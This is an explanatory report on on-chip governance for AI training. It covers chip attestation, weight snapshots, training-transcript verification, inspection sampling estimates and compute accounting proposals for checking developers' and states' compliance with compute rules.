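# On-chip governance for AI training: how monitoring hardware in AI chips would work, and whether it would encourage hidden chip production

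## What is on-chip governance, and why does it start with the chip?

On-chip governance is a proposal to build features into AI chips, the specialised processors that train artificial intelligence, so that someone other than the owner can check what the chips do. Some versions would also limit what the chips can do. The proposal belongs to a wider field called compute governance, which treats computing power ("compute") as the part of AI development that governments can most easily see and control. In a typical design, each chip keeps a small, hard-to-falsify record of its activity, and an inspector compares this record with the owner's account of the models it has trained.

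No government has publicly put such a scheme into force, so the literature consists of designs, estimates of how hard they would be to build, and comparisons with existing measures, mainly chip export controls and nuclear site inspections.

### AI chips and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Google and AMD make accelerators, but Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare them. A gaming graphics card can do much of the same arithmetic, but its links to other chips are slower. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring, used this difference in link speed to distinguish the two kinds of chip.

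The links between chips matter because training a large model is too much work for one chip. A model consists of a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During a training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, calculate how the weights should change to improve the model's output, pool their results, and update the weights. They repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Because the chips must exchange data for every update, developers put them in a single cluster with fast connections. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated that one cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage, cooling and networking. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reported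 that the leading developers train on more than 100,000 H100s.

The standard measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The basic estimate is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running

Suppose 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. (This is a round number for illustration. The sustained rate is well below the advertised peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.) Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The cluster reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly two weeks and 10²⁶ after about 145 days. A cluster with a tenth as many chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would be long out of date by then, so very large training runs have in practice used very large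 clusters.

### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

Developers need data and algorithms as well as compute, so a regulator could in principle start with any of them. But data and algorithms are information. Once someone has published a dataset or a training method, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and withdrawing the original achieves little. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it or decline to rent it out. Finished models are also information. A thief can copy the weights, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original did. This is why there is interest in acting during training.

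Large clusters are also easy to notice because they need big buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. An operator could hide even a large site by building it underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost.

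The supply chain is also very narrow. It begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. Chip factories, or fabs, use the machines to make processors designed by firms such as Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Server makers mount the finished chips, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators wire the servers into clusters. Because each of the early stages has so few producers, Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today to track every new AI chip from the fab onwards.

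High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so rules written for them could exempt phones, cars and home computers. A few manufacturers dominate production of these AI chips, but it is less clear how long that will last. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) warns that the period of their dominance is already narrowing, while the mechanisms that treaties would need most still require years of research.

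Sastry and colleagues name one more advantage, that compute is easy to measure, but this is true mainly for the owner of a cluster. An outsider can count the chips and read the electricity meter, which gives little more than an upper limit on what the site could have trained. As Shavit points out, training a model for a socially useful purpose and training one for crime take the same hardware, and differ at most in the code and data. A busy data centre might also be answering customers' questions with a finished model instead of training a new one. To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs information from inside the building, and the chip is one place to collect it.

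### What an on-chip mechanism is

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware that reports on the chip's use or limits it. Firmware is the low-level software, signed by the manufacturer, that runs the chip. Some mechanisms would need a redesigned chip, while others might need only a firmware update that uses security features already present. Many authors call on-chip mechanisms "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and O'Gara and colleagues extend the term to nearby parts such as network cards and switches.

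Most of the designs rely on remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant party a signed message proving which firmware or software it is running. The chip holds a private cryptographic key that never leaves it, and the verifier receives the matching public key in advance. When the verifier asks for evidence, a protected part of the chip measures, for example, the loaded firmware or the amount of computation done, and signs the result with the private key. If the signature passes a check against the public key, the message came from that chip and nobody changed it on the way. This guarantee holds only as long as the chip's owner cannot read the private key or interfere with the measurement.

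So physical security matters a great deal. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter, while tamper-evident hardware may be easier to alter, but the attempt leaves marks that an inspector can see. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Ansari goes further and argues that tamper evidence is the right standard in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear activities. That seems sensible for a treaty with inspectors, but tamper evidence is much less useful to an exporter whose chips end up somewhere no inspector can visit.

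Existing products already use components like these. An iPhone uses on-chip mechanisms to stop its owner from installing unauthorised applications. Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer video games rely on a small security chip in the player's machine, the Trusted Platform Module, to prevent cheating. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip is a bad precedent. The government presented it as a security device, but it contained a back door through which officials could read private data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts it with Apple's security module to show how much depends on the design.

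The precedents show that the parts exist, but they are weaker evidence that the parts would withstand this use. Chip security has traditionally protected a device's user against outsiders. In on-chip governance, the possible attacker is the owner, who has physical possession of the chip and may have the budget of a state. Commercial products are not usually designed to withstand such an attacker.

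Selling a chip with security features is also not the same as monitoring its use. The H100 already contains counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and no regulator receives the readings. Monitoring would require firmware that records whatever a rule covers, a verifier with the right to see those records, and a registry of who holds each chip, so that the verifier would notice if one went missing. Little of this existed when CNAS reviewed US export controls in December 2024. Exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export or how the holders used them.

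### Provers, verifiers and the covert adversary

The technical literature describes every such arrangement as having a prover and a verifier. The prover owns the chips and has to show that it is complying with a rule, and the verifier checks whether it is. In domestic oversight, the prover is usually a company and the verifier is its government. Under an international agreement, the prover may be a state, and the verifier a rival state or an international body.

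Shavit also assumes that the prover is what cryptographers call a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task much easier. The verifier needs only a good chance of detecting cheating, rather than a way to make it impossible, provided that the prover has something to lose. Inspecting a random sample of chips can provide that chance. Shavit's own scheme, in which chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, depends on such inspections.

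Shavit's assumption is fairer in some cases than in others. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from the earlier CNAS work that divides settings into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In openly adversarial settings, they spend heavily and do not care who knows. A listed company that reports to its home regulator probably belongs near the minimal end. Two governments that both want an agreement to survive fit Shavit's assumption fairly well. A buyer of smuggled chips in an embargoed country may fit it badly, because it has little reputation for compliance left to protect.

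A prover can appear compliant by not tampering with its declared chips and training the forbidden model on chips the verifier doesn't know about. For this reason, Shavit made supply-chain monitoring the third part of his framework, alongside the record on the chip and the owner's documentation of each training run. On-chip monitoring covers only the chips on the verifier's list, and making it more effective on those chips gives a determined cheat more reason to use undeclared ones.

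### Proposed uses, and the thresholds now in law

On-chip mechanisms have three proposed uses. The first is domestic reporting, where a developer could use signed measurements from its chips to support its statement of how much compute a model took. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) thought that verification might appear first at this national level, but they expected companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when it refused to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. The second is enforcing export controls, for instance by checking that a chip is still in the country it was sold to, and CNAS called this an especially promising near-term application. The third and most ambitious is verifying international agreements on AI, where each side would want evidence that did not depend on the other's word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification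 of Frontier AI* found no consensus among experts that hardware could provide such evidence between states.

A measurement of training compute could support domestic reporting, because several laws already use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The higher threshold dates from 2023 and is quickly becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that tens of models would soon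 pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Many papers on on-chip governance still cite the order, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a verifier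 would have to keep measuring after that run ended. Federal policy has moved away from compute altogether. Under an executive order that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarised in June, agencies will select models by classified tests of their cyber capabilities, and developers may then choose whether to give the government early access.

None of these laws sets requirements for the chip itself. Ansari examined the European Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and found that all three jurisdictions relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a training run that a developer had left out.

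## How would a chip prove what was trained on it?

Shavit's 2023 proposal would give a verifier evidence to check developers' self-reported figures against, and much of the later work on monitoring training builds on it. It is a high-level design that identifies several unsolved problems, not a system that anyone could install.

The half-trained model can serve as evidence of what a chip was used to train. A chip that takes part in a training run holds a piece of the model in its memory. If the chip keeps a trace of that piece and the owner keeps a full account of the run, a verifier can test whether the training described in the account leads to that piece. An owner who had trained something forbidden would need a false account that led to the same piece, so the design depends on such an account being very hard to produce.

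### Weight snapshots

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers. Every update changes these numbers, so the shard in a chip's memory is always the result of all the training the run has done so far.

In Shavit's design, the firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments. It copies the shard to the host processor (the ordinary computer chip that manages the accelerator), which saves the copy in the owner's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard and keeps it for the verifier. This record is called a weight snapshot. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless set of weights just before each snapshot.

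A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file with the same string. So a verifier who holds the hash learns nothing useful about the weights, but can demand the original shard months later and check it against the hash. Only the exact numbers that were in memory when the hash was computed will match.

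The hash can stay on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Either way, the weights stay with the owner.

All this assumes that the chip is running the logging firmware. The chip must therefore refuse any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Manufacturers have presumably already signed versions without logging, so the chip must also refuse to return to an older version. It may also have to attest early on that it has the new firmware, or its owner could put off the update until an inspection was due. These measures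 don't help if the verifier suspects the manufacturer of colluding with the owner. Shavit raises that worry for verification between states. A Chinese verifier, for example, would have little reason to rely on an American firm's signature when checking American data centres.

Another difficulty is that different training programs keep the weights in different parts of memory. The firmware could log the regions listed in the owner's program as holding the weights, along with the compiled program, so that the verifier can check the list afterwards. Under a more intrusive option, the chip would run only programs that a trusted server had approved, much as Apple approves software for the iPhone.

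### The training transcript

By itself a shard tells the verifier almost nothing, since the verifier does not know what the other shards contain or even how many there are. The owner has to supply the rest, in the form of a training transcript with three parts:

- the settings of the run, including the model's design, the training code and the random seed (the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices);
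- the training data, in the order in which the model received them;
- a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals during the run.

Developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes. They would also have to keep everything until the verifier has finished with it, which is expensive when one checkpoint can take up terabytes. And they would have to record every random choice so that somebody else could repeat the work.

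A shard can identify one training run because there are so many possible shards. Shavit estimates that there would be far more than 2 to the power of a million even if each weight were rounded to a single binary digit. Training with the true settings and data produces almost exactly the same shard, and an unrelated run would not produce it by chance.

After accepting a transcript as authentic, the verifier can calculate the run's total compute, look for forbidden kinds of data, and test the finished model. A rule could combine these checks, for instance by capping a model's score on certain tests if its training included more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns from the scores its attempts receive.) Owners would need transcripts for small runs too, because a shard from a run of a few hours looks much like one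 from a run of several months.

A government could check a transcript by repeating the whole run to see whether the same model comes out, but this would take as much computing power as the original training. Doing it routinely would require as much computing power as all the country's developers have combined. Two faithful repetitions would also slowly diverge, because thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences build up. Even an exact match would not prove that the transcript was true, because a false one might also end at the right shard. In the crudest case, an owner could say that the shard was just the random starting point of a run that had not begun.

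### Proof of learning, and the harder problem

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had already tackled part of this for a different purpose, which was to settle who owns a model. A developer who claims to have trained a model, and not stolen it, presents a transcript. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *k* updates apart, starts from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, and repeats only those *k* updates with the stated data. The segment passes if

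‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

where W(i+k) is the checkpoint in the transcript, W′(i+k) is the one the verifier reached, and the bars mean the distance between them, treating each model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise. The security of the scheme rests on training being hard to run backwards. A thief who has only the finished weights should struggle to invent a believable path that leads to them.

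Other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, and says that fixing them properly depends on a better mathematical understanding of training.

Monitoring is also harder for the method than settling an ownership dispute. An owner hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript, which a thief has never seen, and can use it to build a forgery. A thief has no reason to spend more on a forgery than the model cost to train, but a state might willingly spend twice that to break a treaty undetected. The verifier also gets only one shard of the model from the chip.

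Shavit called the harder task "proof of training transcript" and defined a protocol for it as a set of rules for how the owner trains and reports, plus a procedure for checking the result. The protocol must accept honest transcripts with high probability. It is "J-efficient" if a check takes at most J units of computing time, and "F-hard" if no forger using less than F can reliably get a substantially different transcript accepted. A good protocol has a small J and a very large F. In 2023 nobody had a protocol that was both efficient and provably hard to fool, and Shavit warned that one might be a long way off.

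The verifier has some advantages under the proposal. The owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The rules can also require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. This stops an owner from passing off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

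The owner can also be required to log a hash of the settings and data order before training begins, when nobody can yet know what the weights will be at a given snapshot. This doesn't carry over easily to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the training data during training. The verifier has only one shard of the model, but Shavit argues, from intuition rather than proof, that inventing the missing parts would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript.

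### Checking without seeing the data

Few companies would hand their data and weights to a regulator, let alone a rival government. Shavit's answer is a "trusted cluster", a modest set of chips that both sides have reason to trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A check would go like this:

1. The owner reports the hashes that its chips logged, with a hashed version of the transcript that goes with each one.
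2. The verifier chooses which segments to test and gives the cluster the relevant hashes.
3. The owner loads the real data, settings and checkpoints. The cluster hashes them and confirms that they match what the owner reported.
4. The cluster repeats the chosen segments and compares the result with the shard from the chip, within the tolerance ε.
5. The cluster runs any tests that the rules call for, such as measuring the model's abilities, and tells the verifier only whether the owner passed.

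The fourth step requires the owner's stored copy of the shard because a hash cannot show that two shards are nearly the same. If the repeated segment differed in one decimal place, its hash would be entirely different. So the cluster uses the hash to confirm that the stored copy is genuine, then compares the numbers in that copy with those from the repeated segment.

This arrangement is difficult because both sides must trust the cluster. The verifier must believe that it computes correctly, and the owner must believe that it leaks nothing. A company and its regulator could perhaps agree on a third party to run one. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure between rival states "a tall order". Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working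 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the hashes, random sampling and repeated segments but drops the requirement for chips that both sides trust. Instead, separate processors from different supply chains would repeat the calculations and cross-check each other.

Cankaya also points out that, with any such check, the verifier cannot tell from a failed match alone whether the cause was fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The threat of detection will deter owners much less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

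### What research has achieved since 2023

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made the first attempt at the harder problem. They noticed that a language model briefly remembers what it has just studied. They measured this with a subtraction:

memorisation of a data point = average error on data held back from training − error on that data point

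In an honest transcript, the figure for each batch of data jumps at the very next checkpoint and then fades. A made-up checkpoint lacks the jump. The verifier can measure the jump by running the model without retraining it, so it can test every segment with a 1% sample of the data, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training.

They also derived the random seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. The owner therefore cannot keep the checkpoints and secretly substitute another dataset.

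Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and on published models with up to a billion. The tests caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. They are weaker against undeclared extra data, since the verifier cannot test whether a model has memorized data the verifier has never seen. Repeating the affected segment of training does reveal the addition, but the verifier has to pick the right segment, and small additions can go undetected. A few undeclared batches would hardly matter under a limit on total compute, but they could violate a ban on a certain kind of data. Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust, do not cover reinforcement learning, and require the verifier to see the confidential material. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one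 at a time.

Hardware noise now looks more manageable than it did. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and gave the rounding decisions to the auditor. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, though only for models of 23 million and 117 million weights. Exact reproduction matters for security because a forger can exploit any tolerance the auditor has to allow.

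A different approach is to record every update as it happens. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the weights before and after each update, together with the data used, and writes the result into a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. The system then replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether they produce the recorded result. This low replay rate is enough to catch sustained cheating. If a trainer falsified 460 updates, the chance that none of them would be replayed is about 1 in 100.

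Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use, and it caught nearly all changes to the data large enough to affect the model. They also prove an upper bound on a cheater's chance of success. The system is the closest anyone has come to what Shavit asked for, but it still falls short. The 2-billion-weight test ran on only two GPUs. The proof assumes a secure way of attesting the checking program, while the faster version they built relies on disguised software that the trainer is not supposed to be able to forge. They aimed to make academic results more trustworthy, and a government with physical control of the machines is much harder to defend against than a researcher trying to top a leaderboard.

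Cryptography might remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an owner could prove that training went as declared without showing anyone the model. The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that certify every step of training from those that certify some property of the result. Property proofs require far less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one that took 131 seconds for the operations it covered in a 13-billion-weight model. The proof shows only how well a finished model does on text that an auditor has chosen, so it takes the same time however long the training lasted, but a verifier cannot use it to check whether the run stayed under a compute threshold.

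In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove the training steps themselves. The owner would commit in advance to hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure, and then to intermediate results during the run. Devices on the network between the machines would hash the traffic as an independent record. The auditor would then pick random entries, and the owner would have to prove that the declared calculation produced them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for training a model with 405 billion weights. Earlier work had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the original training.

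Most of the overhead in the new estimate comes from making the run exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-weight model. The rest is largely theoretical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) at a useful scale. Their plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Both are increasingly important at the frontier, and the plan shares a gap in this area with that of Choi and colleagues, the other of the two most ambitious attempts to verify large-model training from a transcript or a proof.

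Shavit's central problem therefore remains open at the scale that matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that states could probably get around on-chip verification until research had made substantial progress. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool a check that repeats only part of a training run, which is much the same problem as detecting a forged transcript.

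### Why inspectors would still handle the chips

A verifier could do all this from a distance if remote attestation were completely reliable. But according to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally believe that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most of these attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination. Remote reports would therefore be enough for most owners, and physical inspection would deter the few with the means to tamper.

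An inspector would first check the serial number to confirm that this is the chip the verifier selected and that the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector would then check that every hash in the chip's log has a matching transcript, and look for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. The inspection can take place at the data centre or, if the owner does not want foreign inspectors inside, at a neutral site. AI chips usually sit in servers that slide out of their racks, and the owner can remove the storage drives before shipping the servers. An owner who refuses inspection would be treated like a company that will not open its books to an auditor.

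Cankaya is less confident that occasional inspections would be enough. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state hasn't tampered undetected with unguarded hardware, and he assumes cameras, sensors or guards for as long as the system is in use. If he is right, Shavit's sampling would work well enough for companies under a regulator, but a treaty between major powers would need permanent monitoring at the data centres.

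### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating snapshot, or one chip with signs of tampering, is enough, so the verifier draws a sample at random from a registry of everything the owner has. Shavit calculated the number it needs in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T

The symbols mean:

- **s**: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
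- **p**: the probability of catching the run that the verifier wants to achieve
- **H**: the size of the training run, in FLOP
- **a**: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- **T**: the length of the run, in days
- **C**: the number of chips the owner has
- **f**: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- **Tm**: the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest the verifier is willing to wait after the run ends
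- **e**: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

The formula is easier to follow from the inside out. Finishing a run of size H in T days takes at least H/(aT) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of the owner's chips that took part. Snapshots come at random, so some of those chips may go the whole period without one and hold no evidence. The chance that a chip has at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying this chance by the share gives the probability that a single random draw finds evidence. The logarithms give the number of draws needed to bring the chance of missing every time down to 1 − p. If the run lasts longer than one period, the last factor spreads the draws over several periods.

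In one of the paper's cases, an owner with 100,000 H100s does a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the total. The chance that a chip has at least one snapshot after 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Each inspection of a randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. The verifier needs about 62 inspections per period, or roughly 760 a year, close to the 771 in the paper's table.

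Larger runs take far fewer inspections to catch. For the same owner, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) would take about 24,300 inspections a year, nearly a quarter of all the chips, while a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60. The calculation also assumes that the chips always work at full speed. Real runs need more chips or more time, and either gives the verifier more chances to catch them.

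Using fewer chips for longer would barely reduce an owner's chance of being caught. Each round of inspection is less likely to select one of those chips, but the run lasts through more rounds. Shavit found that the probability of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely.

The promised probability of detection applies only to runs that reach 2H operations, where H is the threshold in the formula. If the legal limit is H, a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there. Only later snapshots count, and a run that barely exceeds the limit leaves hardly any. A verifier who wants the guarantee to cover every run above the legal limit can set H to half that limit, but would have to inspect about twice as many chips.

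Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate excludes the people who would run the trusted clusters or keep the registry.

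Measured in H100-equivalents, the world's stock has since passed ten million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. But Shavit's hypothetical chips are faster, and together they amount to 30 million H100-equivalents. The number of inspections depends mainly on total computing power, so by the same formula the stock at the end of 2025 would have needed about 150 inspectors. Another year of sales has since added to that stock. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the American state laws, would cut the number of inspectors to about a tenth. On this evidence, a shortage of inspectors is not the obstacle.

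### Limits in the design

A more serious problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific calculations, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell such work from training. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to handle, because the weights are in memory and the firmware can record them in the same way. Researchers have made some progress on telling workloads apart. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected at least 99.9% of short stretches of hidden training from the electric current a chip drew. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test based on a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training lacks.

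Until such methods are reliable, some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit would also like to spare universities and small research projects the cost of compliance. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner allows the verifier to monitor, and the verifier would have to press for a larger share over time. In the worked example, the forbidden run needed fewer than 4% of the owner's chips, so exempting even 5% of them would leave enough unmonitored chips to carry it out. Older chips that lack the necessary security features leave a similar gap.

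Verification also adds overhead. Each chip would take a snapshot only once every ten days, but the chips in a training run work in step, so when one stops the others may have to wait. A cluster of 3,820 chips would have a pause about every four minutes, and a single run on 100,000 chips would have one about every nine seconds, so the length of each pause matters a great deal. The verifier could ask for fewer snapshots and inspect more chips instead. In the worked example, cutting snapshots to a tenth would raise the number of inspections from 62 a month to about 230. Repeating segments in the trusted cluster also costs money, roughly in proportion to the amount of training. Shavit thinks owners would accept a total overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%, and notes that in arms control, very strict verification can make states less willing to comply.

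Finally, if several owners each contribute a few hundred chips to a shared run, an audit of any one owner is much less likely to find a chip that took part. This is a particular danger under a treaty, since a government could order its companies to pool their chips. Inspectors can counter this by treating all the owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock, which is how Shavit arrived at the figure of 232 inspectors. Sampling worldwide is practical only for the largest runs. Finding a GPT-3-sized run among ten million H100s would take about 2.4 million inspections a year.

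## What other monitoring hardware has been proposed?

Inspectors can use weight snapshots to learn what a chip was training, but only afterwards, by comparing them with the owner's transcript. Other designs would leave inspectors less to do. Some count how much computation a chip performs, regardless of its purpose, while others would stop a chip, or a large group of chips, from doing prohibited work. Depending on the design, the manufacturer might only have to sign a firmware update or might have to redesign the chip.

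### Signed compute accounting

Signed compute accounting applies remote attestation to compute thresholds. Each chip counts its operations and signs the count. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call the signed statement a "receipt". The system can add up receipts from many chips and then remove the detail. If three chips contributed 5, 3 and 2 units of computation to a model, the combined receipt shows a total of 10 units. The verifier sees only a further receipt, which can show just that the total was below 15.

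It is harder to show that a developer has *not* trained a model above the threshold, because the verifier needs to know about everything else the chips did. Petrie and colleagues suggest having the owner account for the data centre's whole capacity. Suppose its chips could perform 100 units of computation in a month. If the receipts show that 60 units were used to answer users' questions, 25 were used for small training runs and 15 were left idle, no capacity remains for an undeclared run. If the receipts cover only 70 units, the verifier will want an explanation for the other 30.

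The sums are useful only if the descriptions attached to them are accurate. A developer could report that 80% of a site was answering questions and 20% was training, when the whole site was working on one large training run. The count of operations would be the same in both cases, so the receipts also have to record which results each chip passed to other chips.

A basic form of monitoring could run on existing hardware. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a record of the software and data loaded into it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using this feature to build credible records of how a model was trained. Nvidia's version was then in early release and covered a single server, not a cluster. A developer could also run software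 that keeps no record, so this approach can provide evidence about declared work but cannot prevent anything. Petrie and Aarne think that may be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the system. They see it more as a stopgap for use between states.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would add a second, independent processor that checks everything the AI chip does. David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came up with the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a design for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, in their *Interim Report*.

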